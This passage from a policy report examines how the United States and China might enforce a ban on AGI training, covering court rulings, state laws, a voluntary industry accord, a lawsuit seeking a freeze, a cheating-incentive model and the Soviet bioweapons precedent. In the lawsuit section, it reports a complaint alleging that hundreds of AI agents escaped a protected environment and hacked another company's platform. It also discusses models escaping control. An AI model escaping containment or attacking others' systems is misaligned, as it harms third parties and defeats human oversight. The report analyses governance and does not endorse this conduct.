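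Two courts have reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

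The case shows how much pressure the executive branch can put on a developer without a safety law. But the Pentagon was punishing a company for limiting what its AI could do. This power might be used against a developer that refused to build a prohibited model for the military, but it would not threaten one that agreed to build it.

The executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary 30-day testing scheme, is the closest thing to a federal release procedure. Mondaq (2026) calls it a marked change for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI down. Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, and that the threshold for submitting a model is classified. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH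 AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked Trump to publish the framework. Keeping the threshold secret may protect sensitive information about what models can do, but it also means that neither Beijing nor the American public can check whether a company should have submitted a model.

### State laws and the effort to override them

California and New York have the country's main binding rules on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its fuller duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

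- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks;
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model;
- tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- send the same office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The last duty makes SB 53 unusually relevant to case A, since a company has to report on a model even if the public never sees it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But the state receives the company's own assessment and cannot order the company to stop. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's plan for selling its shares implies a valuation above $2 trillion.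 The maximum fine for one violation is about one two-millionth of that valuation.

The threshold may also be growing less effective, since Kaplan's account suggests that a company could come close to the frontier without training a model that the law covers. Companies that have already crossed the threshold still have general duties, but a new entrant might have none.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require the developers it covers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's, which has no such prohibition.

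The federal government has tried to weaken state AI laws without yet replacing them. A budget bill would have frozen state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the freeze. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court (Executive Order 14365). He also ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain how federal law applies when a state requires developers to change their models' answers. The FTC's proposal of 1 July 2026 concerns the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems (Inside Privacy, 2026).

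An executive order cannot repeal a state law. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* notes that companies must still obey state AI laws, even those that conflict with the order. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts that the FTC's proposal changes this, since it knows of no state AI law that would force a company to violate the FTC Act. Congress could override the states, possibly through *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Mintz (2026) describes as a bipartisan federal framework. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without writing equivalent duties into federal law, the government would have to rely on voluntary arrangements to learn about a model like the one in case A.

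### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
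2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

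The Accord's most useful feature for a ban on training is its coverage of the training stage. An auditor inside the company in case A might see a model that no government tester had seen. But the auditor reports to the board, and the Accord does not require anyone to tell the government or to stop a dangerous run. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticises the Accord for letting the companies decide how far their own oversight extends. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the world's computing power, did not sign it.

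The Accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, said self-regulation by large technology companies was a proven failure, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

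The law may indirectly penalize a company that publicly promises safeguards and does not deliver them, because the company may be deceiving its customers, which the FTC Act forbids. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) made this argument about earlier pledges to the Biden White House. The argument has gained some force since the FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, expects the companies' safety statements to become evidence in such cases. A company that sells shares to the public also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors about its safeguards.

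These remedies are slow, and they punish false statements more readily than dangerous work. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order, then seeks fines if the company breaks it. JD Supra reports that the agency now wants concrete evidence of unfair or deceptive practices and will not act on speculative harm. This approach is poorly suited to AGI because the government would need to act before the harm occurred. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies are liable under consumer-protection law for what their AI agents do, but that liability applies only after an agent has acted.

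The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled its users, to delete facial-recognition algorithms developed with their photographs. The agency could use the same remedy against an AI developer that broke consumer law. But it would have to prove that the developer acquired the model through the violation, which is harder when the complaint is that the model is too capable.

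### CAISI and the agencies around it

The Fable episode illustrates the gap between expertise and authority that the Asia Society describes. CAISI, the federal testing centre, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Government testers had also examined the safeguards before release. Yet the order came from Lutnick, whose department contains both CAISI and the office that enforces export controls. Even with both expertise and authority, the department issued an order whose technical basis the developer could plausibly dispute.

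A company unhappy with CAISI's questions can still stop cooperating, though the threat of another export order now makes that riskier. Several other bodies would have to help enforce a ban.

| Body | What it can do now | What it lacks for a ban on training |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models that companies provide | Power to demand access or give orders |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Enforces export controls | Authority over Americans' work at home |
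| Department of Energy and its laboratories | Tests models for nuclear risks in secret settings | Authority over private developers |
| Department of War | Excludes suppliers it distrusts | Authority over firms outside defence work |
| FTC | Sues over deception and unfair practices | A rule against dangerous training |
| Justice Department and FBI | Search, arrest and prosecute | A crime to investigate |
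| Super Intelligence Force | Negotiates with companies and coordinates agencies | Legal powers of its own |

The Super Intelligence Force is the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Their joint leadership may help information reach people with power. But American law restricts spying on Americans at home, so the intelligence agencies could not simply search for hidden domestic projects. The FBI could search for them if Congress made such projects a crime.

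### Courts, companies and the attempt to win a halt by lawsuit

A president who ordered a company to stop training under existing law would soon have to defend the order in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Whether to stop the most valuable projects of some of the world's most valuable companies is plainly such a question, and Congress did not mention it in the Defense Production Act or the export laws.

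The company could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export controls on encryption software, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that source code could be protected speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. A training run looks more like industrial activity than speech, so this defence is weaker against a limit on training than against a ban on publishing weights. The company could also demand compensation for lost property, and might insist that inspectors obtain warrants.

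None of these objections would necessarily defeat a carefully written statute. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold the app. The Court accepted Congress's national security reasons even though millions of Americans used the app to speak.

Industry influence may be a bigger obstacle, because it can keep a bill from becoming law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and data-centre operators to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group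 that supports candidates who favour light regulation.

The industry is divided, though. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards, and after the Fable order it called for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. Some customers, meanwhile, object to developers cooperating on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reports that four subscribers have sued the three companies and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow progress. The suit gives companies a reason to avoid a joint pause that no statute protects, even if it fails.

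On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop the development and deployment of new models by major AI companies (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No agency has ordered this. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses as defendants. It cites an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI discovered this only days later. The complaint also quotes the companies' executives on the risk of catastrophe.

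California's unfair competition law allows courts to forbid business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, among them developing AGI and building AI that improves itself. This is the most direct attack on training in any American legal proceeding described here, but it faces several difficulties:

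- **Standing.** Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. These groups argue that they diverted resources from other work, a theory that California's highest court accepted in a medical case in 2023.
- **The underlying wrong.** No statute makes it illegal to develop AGI, so the plaintiffs rely on broader duties not to endanger public health or interfere with other people's computers.
- **The remedy.** A judge may be willing to forbid specific unsafe practices but reluctant to freeze an industry, and the companies would appeal at once.
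- **Coverage.** An injunction would bind the defendants. It would not bind a new company or the small group in case B.

As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response. Even a narrow preliminary injunction against training would be strong evidence against the view that Washington is the weaker enforcer, though it would come from a state judge rather than the federal government.

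### The three test cases under American law

In case A, the United States could probably learn of the project and put pressure on the company, but it could not be confident of stopping the project. Employees might talk, an auditor might object, and California would receive the company's summary of the risks. The government could remove foreign staff from the project, cancel contracts and threaten the company's other products. A company that depended on federal goodwill might give in, as Anthropic did over Fable. If the company resisted, officials would need a court to accept a new reading of an old law. Judges can suspend a doubtful order within days, so the training run could continue in the meantime. This judgement would change if a court upheld a federal order to stop domestic training, or if a company abandoned a major run at the government's request.

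The group in case B breaks no law by training its model. Its run is far below SB 53's threshold, and its American cloud provider has no general duty to report an American customer who rents 1,000 chips. The FBI could investigate if the group stole the chips or planned an attack, but otherwise it would have no reason to look. Discovery would be easier than in China in one respect, because large American cloud companies keep detailed billing records and obey subpoenas. If training above a certain size were a crime, investigators could get a list of likely suspects from those companies within days. They would still miss chips in a private warehouse, and a blind search for test clusters, like the one proposed for China, would show how many they miss.

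Case C depends on the president, who commands the armed forces and directs the Energy Department's laboratories. No current law forbids the armed forces or the laboratories from training AGI. Congress has imposed similar limits before. In 1993 it barred the government's own laboratories from research that could lead to the production of a nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, and it repealed the ban ten years later. Congress also controls budgets and is told about most secret military programmes, though the Pentagon can limit its reports on the most sensitive ones to a few senior members.

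Even so, a determined administration could evade such a law for years. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised surveillance without the warrants that a 1978 law required. A few members of Congress received briefings, but the public learned of the programme only when the New York Times revealed it in December 2005. A free press is an advantage over China's system, but four years would be far too long for a violation of an AGI ban to stay hidden. The prospects in case C would improve if Congress gave independent inspectors access to classified computing sites and made officials personally liable for hiding a project.

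### A statute to close the gaps

Nuclear law offers a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needs a federal licence to possess enriched uranium or run a reactor, and the government can inspect the site and revoke the licence. Congress regulates the dangerous activity itself, whether or not the company sells anything. An equivalent law for AI would need at least these provisions:

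- **A licence for training.** Developers would need approval for runs above a set number of operations, such as the 10^22 that Scher and colleagues propose, even if they never planned to release the result. An agency could lower the number without a new law.
- **Reports from those who own chips.** Data centres and cloud companies would identify large customers, American as well as foreign. To catch the group in case B, the reporting threshold would have to be well below 1,000 H100s.
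- **A power to stop work at once.** Officials could halt a run and secure its weights before a full hearing, and a specialised court would review their evidence within days. Companies would get the clear process that Anthropic asked for, and could not use the appeal to finish training.
- **Serious penalties.** Prison terms for those responsible would matter more than fines that a rich company can treat as a cost. Rewards for informants would help to find hidden projects.
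- **No exemption for the state.** The law would bind military and government laboratories, and inspectors would report to Congress as well as to the president.
- **Protection for joint restraint.** Companies that paused together under the law would be safe from suits like the one that Tanaka describes.

Congress would also have to decide who runs the system. It could turn CAISI into a regulator with technical staff and the power to give orders. Protecting the agency from political pressure would be harder, because the Supreme Court has recently allowed a president to remove members of agencies that Congress meant to be independent.

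Swenson reports that Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November 2026, are stressing the need to regulate AI. If the president vetoed a bill, they would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. A president can also decline to enforce an existing law. After the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement during 2025, and TikTok stayed available in the United States even though the owner had missed the deadline.

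## What each government would gain by enforcing and by cheating

A US president who can leave the TikTok law unenforced could also leave a ban on AGI unenforced, and China's leaders could secretly exempt a favoured project. Each government's choice would depend on what it expects to gain from a secret project, what it would lose if its rival found out, and how much it fears AGI itself.

### When cheating pays

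Suppose both governments have agreed to stop AGI projects, and one of them is considering a secret project of its own. Four quantities matter:

- **p** is the chance that the rival catches the project in time.
- **G** is the cheater's gain if the rival doesn't, such as a military or economic lead.
- **L** is the cheater's loss if the rival does, for example from sanctions or a renewed race.
- **R** is the added risk of disaster that the cheater itself bears, in the same units as the gain.

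On average, cheating is then worth

(1 − p)G − pL − R

This is positive, so cheating pays, unless

p > (G − R)/(G + L)

The units are arbitrary, and only the proportions between G, L and R affect the result.

| G | L | R | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 30% |
| 10 | 30 | 4 | 15% |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 72% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 or more | None |

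If a government would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught, and it sees no danger in AGI, deterring it takes a 50% chance of detection. If it puts the danger at 4 on the same scale, a 30% chance is enough. From there, tripling the penalty lowers the required chance to 15%, while quadrupling the gain with the penalty still at 10 raises it to 72%.

The formula assumes that the cheater bears the risk of disaster even if its rival catches it, because the model might already have escaped or done harm by then. If the rival always caught cheating early enough to prevent a disaster, only an undetected cheater would bear R, and the threshold in the second row would be 37.5% instead of 30%.

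When R is at least as large as G, a government would hold back even if nobody were watching. The two governments then face an assurance problem, because each is willing to stop but fears that the other will not. Suppose G is 10 and R is 12, so a secret project loses 2, and a government that falls behind a rival's secret project loses a further 8 unless it has its own. Leaving aside the chance of detection, a government would start a project if it put the chance of a rival project above one in four. Inspections would then help mainly by reducing each government's fear that the other is cheating.

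### What the model leaves out

The numbers represent leaders' beliefs, which may be badly wrong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. He advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential, but admits that the US government has little influence over these expectations compared with companies seeking investment. In the model, the companies' advertising raises G.

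The model also treats each state as a single person. In reality, a laboratory director or general may weigh the prestige of success but not the risk of disaster that everyone else would bear. L also depends on whether the rival would punish a cheater. Mueller points out that threats lack credibility when carrying them out would hurt the country that made them, and that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A country that receives something valuable every year has more to lose by cheating.

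R might be higher for a secret project than for an open one. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. A secret project would also have fewer outside critics to notice mistakes.

### Why private evasion is a different calculation

In private evasion, the developer decides whether to cheat. It would keep the profit or fame, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, so it might accept a risk that its own government would refuse. Its chance of being caught, p, depends mainly on the domestic police, and its loss if caught, L, may be a prison sentence. If the government intends to shut the project down, it bears part of the risk and gets none of the gain.

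If officials found a working model that a private developer had built in breach of the rules, they might seize it and keep it, turning private evasion into state cheating. In China, public ownership adds to the temptation. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues from July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and says that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. American officials have a similar interest as customers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and now seek defence partnerships.

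An agreement should therefore treat violations by private developers differently from violations by governments. If a government faces the same penalty for reporting an illegal private project as for running an illegal project itself, it has a reason not to report what its police find.

### How Chinese leaders describe the danger

A government that planned to cheat could still warn about AI, because it would give up nothing by doing so. Sacrificing money, speed or military advantage is better evidence that it intends to comply. James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A government can give something up immediately, or it can commit itself in a way that means it would lose something by backing out later.

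Chinese leaders now speak more strongly about AI safety. Xi's speech opening the Shanghai conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, knows of no earlier time when Xi mentioned loss of control specifically for AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks on AI, if at all. Lu thinks it has moved up because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, but leaves open whether the change is sincere.

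MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements by other officials. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations called for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries. MIRI wants an international ban and chose quotations that support its case. The quotations show that Chinese officials can talk about loss of control without political trouble at home, which would make an agreement easier to explain. However, none of the statements led to a project being stopped.

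The State Council's emergency plan goes a little further because it lists AI incidents, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as emergencies for officials to prepare for. But it does not limit what a developer may train.

It is also unclear what Chinese officials mean by safety. Arcesati notes that "controllable" AI can mean AI that is under political control, secure against hackers, or built with domestic technology. According to Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the observers in Shanghai, people close to the regulators define safety as security and control of information. He expects little support in Beijing for proposals about loss of control, and more for proposals about stopping criminals or terrorists from using AI. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, tells a more hopeful anecdote in which a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by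 me".

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gave the fullest official account of the dangers in an essay in a Cyberspace Administration magazine. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen warned of hostile forces spreading political rumours with generative AI, foreign spies collecting data, and easier cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. Chen wants a national platform to monitor AI risks, and laws that cover research and development as well as use. Such laws could apply to the unreleased models that the filing rules leave out.

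However, most of these dangers come from people using AI against China, and one way to counter them is to build stronger AI, so in the model they increase G. Only the danger from China's own systems counts towards R. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen also calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and describes innovation as the driving force of policy and security as its baseline.

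The Chinese Communist Party has a special reason to fear losing control of an AI system, because it tolerates no independent centre of power in China and such a system might become one. Sheehan and Singer point out that a system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. But if engineers promised the Party an obedient AGI, its leaders might see it as the best tool of control they had ever had.

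### How Beijing sees the prize

China's leaders want AI above all for economic growth. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Sheehan and Singer include falling prices and an ageing population among the problems Beijing hopes AI will ease. In October 2025 they judged that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

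Much of this prize would still be available under a ban on AGI, because factories and hospitals can use AI that falls well short of AGI. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. If China's leaders think the same way, the extra gain from a secret AGI project may look smaller to them than to Americans who expect AGI to settle the contest between the two countries.

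China's policy on open weights supports this interpretation. A government would be unlikely to let rivals download its companies' best models if it saw them as decisive weapons, and it would not let anyone download them if it thought they were catastrophically dangerous. By allowing releases such as Kimi K3, Beijing has acted as if both G and R were moderate for the models built so far. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China offers a commercial explanation in the DigiChina forum, arguing that popular free models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

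The export controls that China proposed in October may be a sign that its assessment is changing. But a government might restrict exports to protect trade secrets as easily as to prevent a disaster. When the first reports of such controls appeared in the summer, Arcesati could not tell which motive was behind them.

Beijing also suspects that American warnings are meant to keep China behind. In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A foreign ministry spokesperson responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same article, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's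 access to computing power.

The chip restrictions also weaken deterrence. A threat to cut off chips has little force against a country that is already largely cut off, so L is smaller for China than it could be. American officials could raise L by easing some restrictions for as long as China kept an agreement, but better chips would also make a secret project easier. Chinese participants in Shanghai most often asked for a similar concession, the removal of companies from American sanctions and export-control lists.

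### What developers' safety practice reveals

If either government were already determined to prevent an AI disaster, its leading developers would probably have to test for dangerous capabilities and say what they would do if they found any. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns against catastrophic risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table gives the results for the eight American and Chinese companies, and its last column covers their plans for keeping control of far more powerful AI.

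| Developer | Country | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |

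The three Chinese companies still had not published a safety framework. The reviewers attributed the companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership, and described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had kept the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, however, published a detailed framework. In an interview cited in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who led work on one of the draft AI laws, says that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Zhang, the rules mainly rely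 on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government.

Chinese companies do a great deal of testing when regulators demand it, so thin testing for catastrophic dangers suggests that regulators have not made it a priority. It is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would enforce a ban, because a government can ignore a risk for years and then act suddenly. Some companies may also run tests they never publish. Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them less computing power for safety work. That explanation also serves their commercial interests.

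American companies publish more, but the four highest-ranked have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long favoured aggressive action against AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades rest largely on public documents, which favours companies that publish a lot. But the changes to the pause promises don't depend on the grades.

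Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Every such proposal requires several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that others can check. The companies describe an assurance problem. They say the risk is high enough to justify stopping, but none will stop first. Their offers require no sacrifice until the conditions are met, though a company that then refused to stop would have to explain why.

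### How American leaders see the danger and the prize

Trump's statements on AI risk changed several times in the autumn of 2026, but he repeatedly brought up the US lead over China. On 13 September, responding to calls for a slowdown, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. Five days later he signed the Accord with the AI companies.

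According to Reuters, by early November Trump was telling reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might stifle AI but said that its harmful elements needed careful management. At the same summit, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

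In the model's terms, Trump's R has risen from about zero to a modest level, while his G has stayed high. The condition he attached to guardrails is compatible with a ban that binds both countries, since neither would fall behind, but his opposition to global rules is not. Chinese officials trying to predict American enforcement would also have to allow for him changing his mind again.

The American record on restraining its own developers is mixed. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, giving up information that would be needed to enforce any ban. But his order against Fable and Mythos cost a leading American company business during a race that he says the country must win, so Washington will sometimes put security ahead of speed. That order, however, did not require the government to give up a capability it wanted for itself.

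Companies press for light regulation through direct lobbying and political donations. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI sound more reassuring in public than their commercial conduct and positions on legislation justify. But in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Public opinion could therefore help a law on training pass Congress and make it politically damaging for a president to ignore a defiant company, as in case A. It would have much less effect in case C, because voters cannot object to a classified project they don't know about.

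Both governments currently seem to think the gains from more advanced AI outweigh the danger. Chinese leaders speak more readily than American leaders about loss of control, and less readily about winning. Neither government is known to have given up a valuable AI capability because it feared a catastrophe, so neither can yet count on the other to hold back without inspections.

### Case C and the Soviet biological weapons programme

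The closest historical parallel to case C is the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons. In April 1972 the Soviets signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids members to make or keep such weapons. Within about two years their leaders had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines, to conceal a large new weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

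The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. A suspicious government could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected the truth, but Western scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade.

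In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and provided strong proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they wanted his reforms and other arms agreements to succeed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

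In the model's terms, p was close to zero for 17 years. L was also small, since Moscow faced little punishment even after its rivals had a witness. G was probably modest too, because the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads, but its leaders still cheated. The programme grew in the years after the deaths at Sverdlovsk, which suggests that leaders may discount a risk that falls mainly on ordinary citizens.

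Fear may have driven the Soviet programme as much as ambition did. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks, but many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans had continued in secret. Giving up the weapons did not reassure the Soviet side, which had no inspectors to confirm it.

AGI development most resembles the Soviet bioweapons program in how it could be concealed. A laboratory that trains AI for weather forecasting or medicine looks much like one that trains a prohibited model, just as a vaccine factory can resemble a bioweapons plant. The Soviet leadership also didn't tell many of its own diplomats about the program. Similarly, a Chinese or American negotiator might sincerely deny a project that exists.

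In other respects AGI is different, and not always in a reassuring way:

- **The prize may be larger.** Soviet leaders broke the convention for weapons of doubtful use. If leaders believed that AGI would decide the contest between the two countries, they would have a much stronger reason to cheat.
- **The danger may reach the leaders.** Anthrax in a provincial city did not threaten the Kremlin. An AGI beyond human control might, and leaders who believed this would be more careful than their Soviet predecessors.
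- **Success may come faster.** Germ weapons need factories and stocks that last for years. A secret training run could finish in months, long before a defector like Pasechnik came forward.
- **The rules could be better.** An AGI agreement could include the inspections that the 1972 convention lacked.

The Soviet case is also a single example from a state that no longer exists, so it cannot show how likely China is to cheat. China joined the convention in 1984. The US State Department has long said that China had an offensive programme before then and has not shown that it eliminated the programme. China denies ever having had one.

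In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American projects that had built a small germ factory and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and had planned to make a stronger strain of anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention or came close to doing so. A military laboratory could defend a prohibited AI model in the same way, by saying it needed the model to study the threat.

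### Acts that would show real willingness

The most convincing act would be one that a government planning to cheat would want to avoid. For China, this could be a published limit on training that explicitly covered the armed forces as well as companies, followed by an order that stopped a national champion such as DeepSeek at that limit. The limit would be much more convincing once a Chinese company was about to cross it, because while Chinese models are still well below a fixed limit, it would barely restrict them and would hold back the Americans first.

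A smaller step would be for China to forbid a company to release a leading model's weights, explicitly on grounds of catastrophic risk. Graylin reports that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, so the company would lose revenue if the ban made it less appealing to foreign users. However, if the company could keep developing the model in private, the ban would show that the government was concerned about misuse, but not that it was willing to give up AGI.

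The strongest step the United States could take would be to halt a frontier project at home while it was still ahead, especially a project that the Pentagon wanted. A statute with no military exemption would also bind later presidents, to the extent that Congress and the courts could make them obey it. Offering to ease chip restrictions in return for Chinese compliance would reduce the United States' advantage and give China something to lose if it cheated.

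Both governments have reasons to wait for the other to go first. They could reduce the risk by each suspending one comparable project for a fixed period, so that a government whose rival cheated would lose only a few months. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions, so even this might not change many minds. Each government would also need a way to confirm that the other's project had stopped and had not just moved to another building.

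## How one state could check that the other is enforcing

To rely on a ban, each government would have to check three things about the other:

- **Declared sites.** The data centres on the other state's official list keep to the limits.
- **Undeclared sites.** The other state has no data centres or stocks of chips missing from that list.
- **Domestic enforcement.** The other state really looks for violators on its territory and punishes those it finds.

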